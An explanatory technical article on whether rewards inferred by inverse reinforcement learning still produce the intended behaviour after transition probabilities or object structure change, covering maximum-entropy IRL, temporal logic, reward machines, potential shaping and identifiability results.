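# Whether objectives learned from demonstrations generalise when the environment changes

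## What does it mean for an objective learned from demonstrations to generalise?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an objective from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states, with or without actions, that someone produced while doing a task. These methods produce a reward, a number for each step, under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A machine can then plan its own behaviour to maximise its total reward. The learned objective generalises if planning with it still produces the intended behaviour after the environment changes.

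Suppose a person demonstrates two tasks. The first is stacking loose blocks into a single tower, and the second is folding a shirt by folding the left sleeve, then the right sleeve, then the body in half from top to bottom. Recordings of the first task show four particular blocks and one particular gripper, and recordings of the second show one shirt of one cut. Most of these details are incidental. Someone who had watched the demonstrations would know how to stack five blocks or fold a hoodie without further instruction, but a learning algorithm has only the recordings, which have no labels separating the task from its setting.

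### States, actions and rewards

IRL usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount. In the blocks task, a state is an arrangement of the blocks, and an action moves one block. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, a block might land where the robot aims it nine times in ten and otherwise fall to the floor. The reward might be 1 whenever all the blocks stand in one tower and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps from now counts for about 0.59.

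"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The standard reward also depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

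An optimal policy has the highest possible value. Planning and ordinary reinforcement learning are used to find such a policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to infer the reward from behaviour.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring its objective

Behaviour cloning uses demonstrations more directly, by copying them. It fits a policy that maps each recorded state to the demonstrator's action, and it needs no reward. However, the right action depends on circumstances that the recordings hold fixed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where repeating an expert's trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. The blocks task has the same problem. With a reliable gripper, the arm's quickest path may pass directly over the half-built tower. A policy cloned from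 those demonstrations will keep taking that path even if the gripper starts to drop things often, when a detour would be better.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) propose inferring the reward from demonstrations instead of copying the policy. They call the reward, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, "build one tower" is shorter than a list of moves for every arrangement of blocks, and it is still the right instruction when the gripper deteriorates.

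Their method rests on an exact condition. Suppose the demonstrated action in every state carries the label $a_1$, and let the matrix $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities for action $a$. The demonstrated policy is optimal for a reward vector $R$, with one entry per state, if and only if every other action $a$ satisfies

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0$$

in every entry. The factor $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value of following the demonstrated policy from each state. The factor in front of it compares where the demonstrated action leads with where the alternative leads. So the condition amounts to a demand that no single deviation leads, on average, to a better future. Many rewards meet it, including a reward of zero everywhere. And the transition probabilities sit inside it, which means that the fit between a reward and some behaviour is always a fit within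 one environment.

Abbeel and Ng rightly call the reward's superiority over the policy a "presupposition" on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change in transition noise can make a policy unusable while the reward stays valid. This is convincing for the demonstrator's own reward, but an inferred reward may be a different one that happens to fit the demonstrations. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people choose routes and activities, argues similarly that a planner can reuse a learned preference for safe roads on a new network only if the learning has captured a stable preference rather than one city's congestion or the quirks of its sensors.

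### Maximum-entropy IRL

Most later methods describe each state by a short list of numerical features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has collided or is in the middle lane, and the weights $w$ express how much each feature matters. Abbeel and Ng showed that, under this assumption, a policy with the same expected feature totals as the expert earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. If the totals differ by at most ε, so do the expected rewards, provided the weights are suitably bounded. They point out that their algorithm can therefore match the expert's performance without finding the expert's reward. The guarantee covers only the MDP in which the feature totals were matched.

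Many different patterns of behaviour can share the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions over sequences that match the demonstrated totals, take the one that is otherwise least committed. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

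$$P(\zeta) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(w \cdot \sum_{s \in \zeta} \phi(s)\Big)$$

where ζ is a sequence of states and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Sequences with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a sequence about 2.7 times as likely. A demonstrator who sometimes blunders is therefore no contradiction, only a less probable event. Training adjusts the weights until the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated averages. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, treats random outcomes properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

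The 2008 method did well on the problem that motivated it, predicting drivers' routes. Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn one set of weights over 22 features, such as road type and turns. For 53% of held-out trips, the predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's route, compared with 43% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The weights carried over from one destination to another, but the road network was the same throughout.

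The formula adds up feature values, so their order does not affect the total. Suppose a shirt-folding model has three features, each equal to 1 in the state directly after one of the three folds. Every sequence that includes each fold once has the same total, so the model gives the usual order and a bizarre one the same probability. Maximum-entropy IRL matches average feature counts and ignores order. A designer can add a feature such as "body folded while a sleeve still sticks out", so that this mistake changes the total. But the designer has to know in advance which orderings matter, and the demonstrations were supposed to provide that information.

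### Describing a world by its objects

An MDP treats each state as indivisible. Saying that two worlds contain different objects but call for the same task requires a description with more structure. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses trial and error to learn logical rules for stacking blocks, uses a typical one. Its training world has five entities: blocks a, b, c and d, and the floor. The relation on(X, Y) holds when block X rests directly on Y, and the property top(X) holds when X is the highest block in its column. If one column has a at the bottom, b in the middle and c at the top, and d stands alone, then on(b, a), on(c, b), top(c) and top(d) are all true.

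A grounded statement names particular objects. For example, "on(b, a), on(c, b) and on(d, c)" describes a finished tower of four blocks but doesn't cover a fifth. A lifted statement uses variables and quantifiers instead, as in "exactly one block X satisfies on(X, floor)". If each block can carry only one other, this is true exactly when all the blocks form a single tower, regardless of their number or names. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) was the first work to treat both lifted objectives and order-sensitive objectives in one probabilistic model. It illustrates the difference between grounded and lifted objectives with clothes. A reward for the relation "symmetric" applies to more garments than a reward for "the left and right sleeves are symmetric".

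Besides a reward, which scores outcomes, a planner needs an action model, which predicts what each action will do. The rule for moving block X onto Y would list the preconditions (nothing rests on X, and Y is either the floor or a block with nothing on it) and the effect (X now rests on Y and no longer on its old support). Because X and Y are variables, one rule covers every pair of blocks. Rules can also include probabilities. *Learning Probabilistic Relational Dynamics for Multiple Tasks* (2012) reports learning such rules from examples in several blocks worlds, including a "slippery gripper" world, where experience from related tasks reduced the number of examples needed for accurate predictions.

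### Two ways an environment can change

A probability shift changes the transition probabilities but not the states, actions or objects. With the worn gripper, for example, the same four blocks can form the same arrangements, but a move that used to fail one time in ten now fails four times in ten. Much of the theory of reward transfer deals only with this case. For instance, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the new environment as one with the same states and actions but possibly different transition probabilities, starting state and discount, together with a limit on some cost.

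A structural change alters the number of objects, their relations, or which events cause or constrain which. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (2020) tested a change in the number of objects by training an agent to stack three, four or five blocks and then giving it six or seven. The agent learned from rewards, without a demonstrator. Five blocks can form 501 different arrangements and seven can form 37,633, so a reward stored as one number per arrangement has no values for arrangements of more than five blocks. Clothes raise the same difficulty. Xie and colleagues represent a garment by the edges of its outline, and a hoodie has a different number of edges from a T-shirt.

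Changes in causal structure are subtler. Suppose a chute delivers the blocks one at a time, largest first. Every demonstration then shows the largest block at the bottom, and a planner whose objective ignores order will also put it there, because the chute allows no other order. If the chute is removed and all the blocks are on the table, the planner can start with any of them, and it will keep the old order only if its objective favours that order. We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether it should, because the person may have cared about the order or merely put up with the chute.

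### Testing a learned objective

Xie and colleagues set out a four-step procedure. First, the agent learns an objective in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Second, the experimenter moves the agent to an environment with a probability shift, a structural change or both. Third, the agent receives a correct model of the new environment and makes a new plan using the same objective. Fourth, the experimenter judges the resulting behaviour.

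Judging behaviour is better than inspecting the reward's numbers. Arora and Doshi point out that doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policy the same, whereas two rewards that differ in only a few states can lead to very different conduct. Counting the states in which two policies agree is unreliable as well, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. They recommend comparing how much true reward each policy earns. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a formula for a learned reward $r$ and a new environment with dynamics $P$:

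$$\text{SubOpt}(r, P) = V_P^{\star}(r^{E}) - V_P^{\pi_P(r)}(r^{E})$$

Here $r^E$ is the expert's true reward. The first term is the highest return under $r^E$ that any policy could achieve in the new environment. The second is the return under $r^E$ of the policy planned from the learned reward. A gap of zero means the learned reward transfers perfectly.

The formula requires the true reward, which is known only when the experimenter has built the task. Nobody can write down the true reward for folding a shirt, so Xie and colleagues use substitutes. If there is only one correct sequence, they measure the probability that the planned behaviour follows it. Otherwise, they measure how well the planned behaviour agrees with the demonstrations in average counts and in order.

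Replanning matters because an agent can behave badly in a new environment for several reasons. Its model of what its actions do may be outdated, it may search too little to find a good plan, or it may be pursuing the wrong objective. A correct model removes the first cause. If the planner also finds the best plan for its objective, as it can in small problems, any remaining shortfall from the best possible score is due to the objective. In larger problems, planners search only part of the possibilities, so weak search can also lower the score. Running the same planner with the true reward helps separate the two effects. Suppose the best possible score is 10, and the planner scores 9 with the true reward and 5 with the learned one. Then weak search accounts for about one point of the loss and the objective for about four.

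Villin and colleagues applied the test to randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and five actions, using 100 demonstrations and 1,000 unseen environments that differed only in their dynamics. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the learned reward had a worst-case gap of 18.2 (in hundredths of a unit of value), and a cloned policy had a gap of 15.1. When that environment was drawn from a more uneven collection, the gaps were 24.4 and 20.0. These are artificial problems, and the features only identified individual states and actions, so there was little general structure for the reward to capture. Still, the cloned policy had the smaller gap even though it stayed fixed, while the planner using the learned reward received the new transition probabilities each time.

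## Why can a reward fail when only the probabilities change?

A reward that fits every demonstration can still make the wrong action optimal once the transition probabilities change. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. An agent in a starting state chooses between two actions. Action $a_1$ always leads to the goal, but the agent first spends one step in a bad state, such as bumping into a table. Action $a_2$ leads through a harmless state to the goal with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent enters a different bad state and stays there forever.

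The task is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal without hitting a bad state. That probability is 0 under $a_1$ and $1-p$ under $a_2$, so $a_2$ is the right choice for every $p$ below 1.

### Counting bad steps

Suppose a designer, or an IRL algorithm, settles on a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty $r$ for each step in a bad state. The agent that takes $a_1$ pays the penalty after one step and collects the reward after two:

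$$V(a_1) = \gamma^2 - \gamma r$$

The agent that takes $a_2$ collects the reward with probability $1-p$. Otherwise it pays $r$ on every step from the first onwards, which adds up to $\gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. So

$$V(a_2) = (1-p)\gamma^2 - \frac{p\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that $a_2$ has the higher value when $r(1-\gamma-p) > \gamma p(1-\gamma)$. If $p$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$, this gives a minimum penalty:

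$$r > \frac{\gamma p(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma-p}$$

If $p \ge 1-\gamma$, the left-hand side of the earlier inequality is zero or negative for every penalty, so no penalty works. Here are the numbers for $\gamma = 0.8$.

| Slip probability $p$ | Discounted bad steps expected under $a_1$ | Discounted bad steps expected under $a_2$ | Penalty needed for $a_2$ to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | more than 0.05 |
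| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | more than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.6 | more than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.76 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none works |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.2 | none works |

A penalty of 0.2 produces the right behaviour at $p = 0.1$ but stops doing so near $p = 0.11$. Demonstrations recorded at $p = 0.1$ cannot reveal this failure, because penalties of 0.2 and 20 both make the demonstrated action optimal there.

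The middle columns show why the reward fails. A reward of this kind adds up bad steps, but the task depends only on whether there are any. Once $p$ exceeds 0.2, $a_2$ leads to more bad steps on average than $a_1$, so raising the penalty lowers the value of $a_2$ more. A higher discount factor makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, no penalty works once the agent slips one time in a hundred.

At $p = 0.3$, the only penalties that satisfy the inequality are negative. The designer would have to give the agent a reward of more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state, which Littman and colleagues call "tantamount to rewarding the agent for bumping into things". Xie and colleagues, who test a learned utility on this example, wrongly report that the penalty must be larger than 0.48. With a penalty of 0.5, $a_1$ has a value of 0.24 and $a_2$ has −0.15, so the agent bumps into the table.

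The example assumes that both bad states carry the same penalty. Suppose instead that the penalty is 1 for the table and 0 for the trap. Then $a_1$ is worth −0.16 and $a_2$ is worth $0.64(1-p)$, so this Markovian reward picks the right action at every $p$ below 1. Xie and colleagues' claim that any Markovian reward that works here depends on $p$ is therefore too strong. But this reward no longer expresses "avoid bad states", because it gives the worst outcome no penalty and is fitted to one particular layout. A cloned policy that always takes $a_2$ also stays right at every $p$, because the right action in this example never changes.

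### A reward with memory

The repair is to pay 1 for reaching the goal only if the agent has visited no bad state on the way, and to drop the penalties. Now $a_1$ earns 0 and $a_2$ earns $(1-p)\gamma^2$, so $a_2$ wins for every $p$ below 1. (At one point the 2017 text names $a_1$ as the action that the repaired objective selects, which is a slip for $a_2$.)

This reward is non-Markovian because the same goal state gives 1 if the agent has avoided every bad state and 0 if it has entered one. If the designer redefines the state as the agent's position plus one bit recording whether it has entered a bad state, the reward depends only on the current state and ordinary planning methods apply again. Ending the episode at the first bad state has the same effect, because the agent can get no reward afterwards.

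### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify and verify the behaviour of systems, is a compact language for rules of this sort. Its formulas combine statements about the current state, such as "bad" or "goal", with "not", "and", "or" and four operators over time: next, always, eventually and until. The rule in the example is

$$\neg\,\text{bad}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{goal}$$

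or "not bad until goal". It is true of a sequence if the agent eventually reaches the goal and no earlier state is bad. The agent then maximises the probability that the formula comes out true. Nobody has to put a price on bumping into a table.

Littman and colleagues illustrate the operators on a grid of 25 cells, where each move has a 2% chance of going in a different direction. The agent must reach a red cell without touching blue, and then reach a green cell. In one layout, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The planned path goes around the wall to red and then straight through it to green, because the agent only has to avoid blue until it reaches red. This path would be hard to produce with separate rewards for red and green, since either cell would then be a sensible place to stop.

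Unbounded formulas cause difficulty when the agent has to learn the environment by trial and error. For example, suppose the formula is "always good" and the agent has two actions, one that never leaves the good state and another that leaves it one time in a billion. Always taking the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1, but always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0, because over an endless run the agent eventually leaves the good state. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell the two actions apart.

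Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved how general the problem is in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. An algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of samples if and only if some fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Not bad until goal" does not meet this condition, because an agent can wander among harmless states for any length of time.

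Their argument uses two environments that look the same until the agent reaches a goal or falls into a trap. In one, each use of $a_1$ reaches the goal with probability $p$ and each use of $a_2$ falls into the trap with probability $p$; in the other, the actions swap roles. Otherwise, nothing changes. An agent that has seen neither event can only guess which action is good, and the probability of seeing one in $N$ trials is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, that is about 0.1% for 1,000 trials. However many trials an algorithm uses, $p$ can be so small that the algorithm will probably have to guess.

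This theorem is about learning transition probabilities from samples. In the test that Xie and colleagues propose, the agent receives a correct model of the new environment and can calculate the probability of satisfying a formula directly, so the theorem is no objection to using LTL there. The objection applies when the model is only approximately right, because for "always good" an error of one in a billion can turn the best action into the worst.

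The geometric version of the logic (GLTL), which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes this sensitivity. Each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring on every step, so "always good" becomes "good until the operator expires". Suppose that chance is 0.1 and an action leaves the good state with probability ε per step. Littman and colleagues give the probability of success as 0.1/(0.1 + ε), which is 1 when ε is 0 and 0.99 when ε is 0.001, so a small error in the model leads to a small error in the value.

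The drawback of an expiring window is that it favours speed. Suppose the window closes with probability 0.01 per step, and the agent can take either a safe route of 100 steps or a route of 10 steps with a 20% risk of hitting something bad. The safe route succeeds before the window closes about 37% of the time and the risky one about 72% of the time, so the agent takes the risky one. Without the expiry, "not bad until goal" would favour the safe route. The formula can stay the same across environments, but the expiry rate has to suit the length of the task. The discounted reward with memory has the same bias.

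Other researchers have translated LTL formulas into automata that give ordinary rewards. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), which reviews these methods, the translations have tuning parameters, and the resulting policy is optimal for the original formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) represents the memory as a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. A labelling function labels each state of the environment, for example as "bad", "goal" or "neither". On every step, the machine's current node and the new label determine its next node and the reward. The example needs three nodes: clean, spoiled and finished. The label "bad" moves the machine from clean to spoiled, where it stays. The label "goal" moves it from clean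 to finished and gives a reward of 1. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same design, with an accepting node for success and a rejecting node for failure that the agent cannot undo.

Planning takes place over pairs of an environment state $s$ and a machine node $u$. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, write the transition probabilities of the combined process as

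$$P'(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[u' = \delta(u, L(s'))\big]$$

where $L$ is the labelling function, $\delta$ gives the machine's next node, and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A probability shift alters only the factor $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The machine and the labels stay as they were, which is why a rule that is right at $p = 0.1$ is still right at $p = 0.3$. New objects are another matter, because they create states that the labelling function may not cover.

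Reward machines can express sequences, loops and conditions, and they have the same expressive power as regular languages. Their memory is finite, so they cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, no reward machine could check that a robot has laid as many forks as knives when there is no limit on either.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

A Markovian reward would have worked in the Littman example with separate penalties for the two bad states. But in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward, even when the designer can choose any number for each state and action. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences, and they find inexpressible tasks under each definition.

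Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A similar problem arises in folding a shirt if both sleeves must be folded in the same direction, forwards or backwards, and the state does not record how the left sleeve was folded. Let $F_L$ and $B_L$ be the discounted rewards for folding the left sleeve forwards and backwards, and $F_R$ and $B_R$ those for the right. The acceptable totals are $F_L + F_R$ and $B_L + B_R$, and the unacceptable ones are $F_L + B_R$ and $B_L + F_R$. The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be higher than both unacceptable totals. The problem disappears if the state records how the left sleeve was folded.

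Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible by a reward in each of several environments that differ only in their probabilities, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. They conclude that a designer has to know which environment the agent will face. They also give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that takes a finite list of environments and finds a common reward if one exists. This is useful to a designer who can list the likely probabilities and the acceptable policies, but someone who has only demonstrations doesn't have the list of policies.

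Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they examined, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markovian reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recounts a theorem that a Markovian reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility, and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by γ. "Not bad until goal" breaks this condition because, after a bad step, reaching the goal is worth no more than missing it, so the difference falls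 to zero. However, the theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, and a discount of zero at every bad state would express the rule, which is the same repair as ending the episode there.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express three further classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does. The theorem about several environments matters most for probability shifts, because it covers tasks that seem expressible in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.

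### Learning temporal rules from demonstrations

All of this helps a designer who already knows the rule. Recovering the rule from demonstrations is harder, because there are an enormous number of possible formulas and many fit the same demonstrations. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) treats a rule as a yes-or-no reward for a whole sequence. It uses the maximum-entropy principle to calculate how probable the demonstrations would be under each candidate rule, then searches a large pool for the most probable rule.

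*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the search's running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extended the search to automata in general, though still over a small set of predefined predicates.

Shehab and colleagues infer reward machines from differences in a demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the machine must be in a different node after each. Their 2025 algorithm collects all such pairs of histories, and a logic solver finds the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in each pair to different nodes. A version of IRL then infers the rewards. They prove that the histories never need to be longer than the number of states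 times the square of the largest allowed number of nodes.

In practice, far shorter histories can be enough. For a robot patrolling four rooms in order on a 16-cell grid, with a four-node machine, histories of length 256 are guaranteed to be enough, but length 6 was sufficient to recover the machine exactly, apart from the names of its nodes.

The result was less clear-cut in a block-stacking task, where the robot had to build arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. More than 1,000 four-node machines fitted the policy, because the robot acted at random both after succeeding and after failing, so its later behaviour did not show which had happened. In general, the algorithm cannot distinguish between machines that produce the same behaviour in the environment of the demonstrations. It also needs the demonstrator's exact action probabilities,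 which a finite set of recordings can only approximate.

That method takes the labels as given. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the reward machine and the labels from states alone. On the patrol task, storing every informative pair of histories up to length 9 required about 414 million pairs. A version that queries only pairs likely to rule out many candidates needed about 0.3 million. In its better setting, it found the correct machine and labels in 96.6% of 30 trials. The method also succeeded on a second layout of the rooms, but it learned the machine afresh there, so this did not test transfer.

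*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) does report a transfer test. Its system already has the reward for completing the task and learns only the constraint that the demonstrator obeyed. A genetic algorithm searches for a temporal formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the system's own earlier attempts violate. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that earns the most reward while obeying the formula. The two steps repeat, and the formulas gradually become stricter because each attempt exploits whatever the last formula failed to forbid.

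Cho and colleagues used 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation tasks, and 100 each for wiping a surface and for fitting a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation rule was to always avoid red regions and to avoid blue regions until reaching green. They then applied the learned formulas to a larger workspace with different regions, to wavy surfaces instead of flat ones, and to holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. In each new environment, the system trained a new policy using the old formula.

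Five comparison methods learned either hierarchical rewards or constraints without temporal structure. They broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of test runs, except for a hierarchical IRL method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, but on the peg task that rate was still 63.3%.

Most of that failure seems to come from the policy training, which treats the formula as a soft constraint. Among runs that obeyed an example learned formula for the peg task, Cho and colleagues found that 11.2% violated the true rule. The figure was 1.3% for the red-and-blue rule and 18.5% for a rule about visiting three colours in order, where the learned formula had almost the right distances but a different logical structure. A real robot arm also inserted pegs at three new angles, after four hours of further training for each. These results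 are encouraging for temporal rules, but the tests changed shapes and layouts, and none isolated a probability shift.

Slips can also cause this kind of learning to reject a correct rule. ILCL gives a formula a score of zero if even one demonstration violates it. In the Littman example at $p = 0.1$, a demonstrator who always makes the right choice still lands in the trap one time in ten. The chance that 20 demonstrations all avoid the trap is about 12%, so a learner this strict would usually discard the correct rule, "not bad until goal".

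When recordings have errors or gaps, *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that the formula need only hold for at least one sequence in a group of similar sequences around each recorded one. With uncertain data, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. It addresses faulty sensors, but a slip is a real event that the sensors recorded correctly. The probabilistic approach of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suits slips better because it models a demonstrator in a random environment, where someone can follow the right rule and still fail.

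## Which environments must the demonstrations come from for the reward to transfer?

Even when a Markovian reward can express the task, the learned reward may fail after a probability shift, because many rewards fit the same behaviour and the algorithm may choose the wrong one. More recordings from the same environment do not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards often fit equally well even with unlimited data. Recordings from other environments can help if those environments differ in the right way.

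### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy alone. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The proof that it is harmless takes one line. Over a whole sequence, the extra terms add up to

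$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential added at one step is subtracted again at the next. The value of every policy from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make a wrong policy optimal in some MDP.

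Nothing in the proof depends on the transition probabilities, so shaping might seem harmless for transfer too. The trouble is that IRL often stores a reward as one number per state and action. The shaping term must then average over next states, using the probabilities of the environment where the demonstrations took place:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

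If $P$ changes later, the reward still contains the old probabilities.

Suppose a robot arm is about to place the last block on a tower and can take a direct path or a detour. A finished tower earns a reward of 1 on every step from then on, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9. A dropped block earns nothing and ends the attempt. With a firm gripper, the direct path succeeds 90% of the time and the detour 80%. With a worn gripper, the figures are 50% and 70%.

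If the finished tower has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward for standing at a finished tower is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 for choosing the direct path and 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 for choosing the detour.

| Reward used for planning | Gripper | Value of direct path | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Firm | 8.1 | 7.2 |
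| Shaped | Firm | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| True | Worn | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Shaped | Worn | 8.1 | 7.2 |

No recording made with the firm gripper could distinguish the two rewards. Once the gripper is worn, the shaped reward sends the arm along the wrong path, even though the planner uses the new probabilities. The shaped reward is given only for choosing the demonstrator's actions, so maximising it is equivalent to cloning the demonstrator's policy.

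Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) made this argument in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found cases where a learned reward simply encouraged the agent to mimic the expert. They also claimed that the problem applies to rewards on transitions $(s,a,s')$, which is too strong because the cancellation above works under any dynamics. However, their example uses rewards on states and actions, where the problem is real.

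### What one environment leaves open

Most of the theory assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for the entropy of its action choices. Such an expert takes better actions more often but never rules out the others, so its action probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. Even this leaves a lot open. By a theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, anyone who knows the expert's policy π exactly can pick an arbitrary function $v$ and construct the reward

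$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The policy π is optimal for this reward, and $v$ is its value function. The demonstrations therefore leave one number per state undetermined. Four blocks can form 73 arrangements, so a reward for stacking them has 73 undetermined numbers, however long the demonstrations are.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general negative result. They considered the three usual models of a demonstrator:

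- an optimal one, who takes only the best actions
- a Boltzmann-rational one, who takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value
- one who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as above

None of the three guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount change.

The discount matters because the cancellation in potential shaping depends on it. If a reward contains a shaping term built with discount $\gamma_1$ and the agent plans with $\gamma_2$, the extra terms add up to

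$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

A more impatient planner is thus rewarded for visiting states of high potential, whether or not they matter to the task. The same problem can arise without any transfer if the IRL algorithm assumes a different discount from the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers tend to choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

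Transfer to new starting states, by contrast, is trivial. An optimal policy is best from every state, so it remains optimal when the agent starts somewhere new. This assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is known in every state, but a finite set of recordings may not cover them all.

The negative result is about exact agreement between optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expect small changes in the environment to do little damage. They also note that the result may not hold if something is known about the reward in advance. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount does not affect which policies are optimal.

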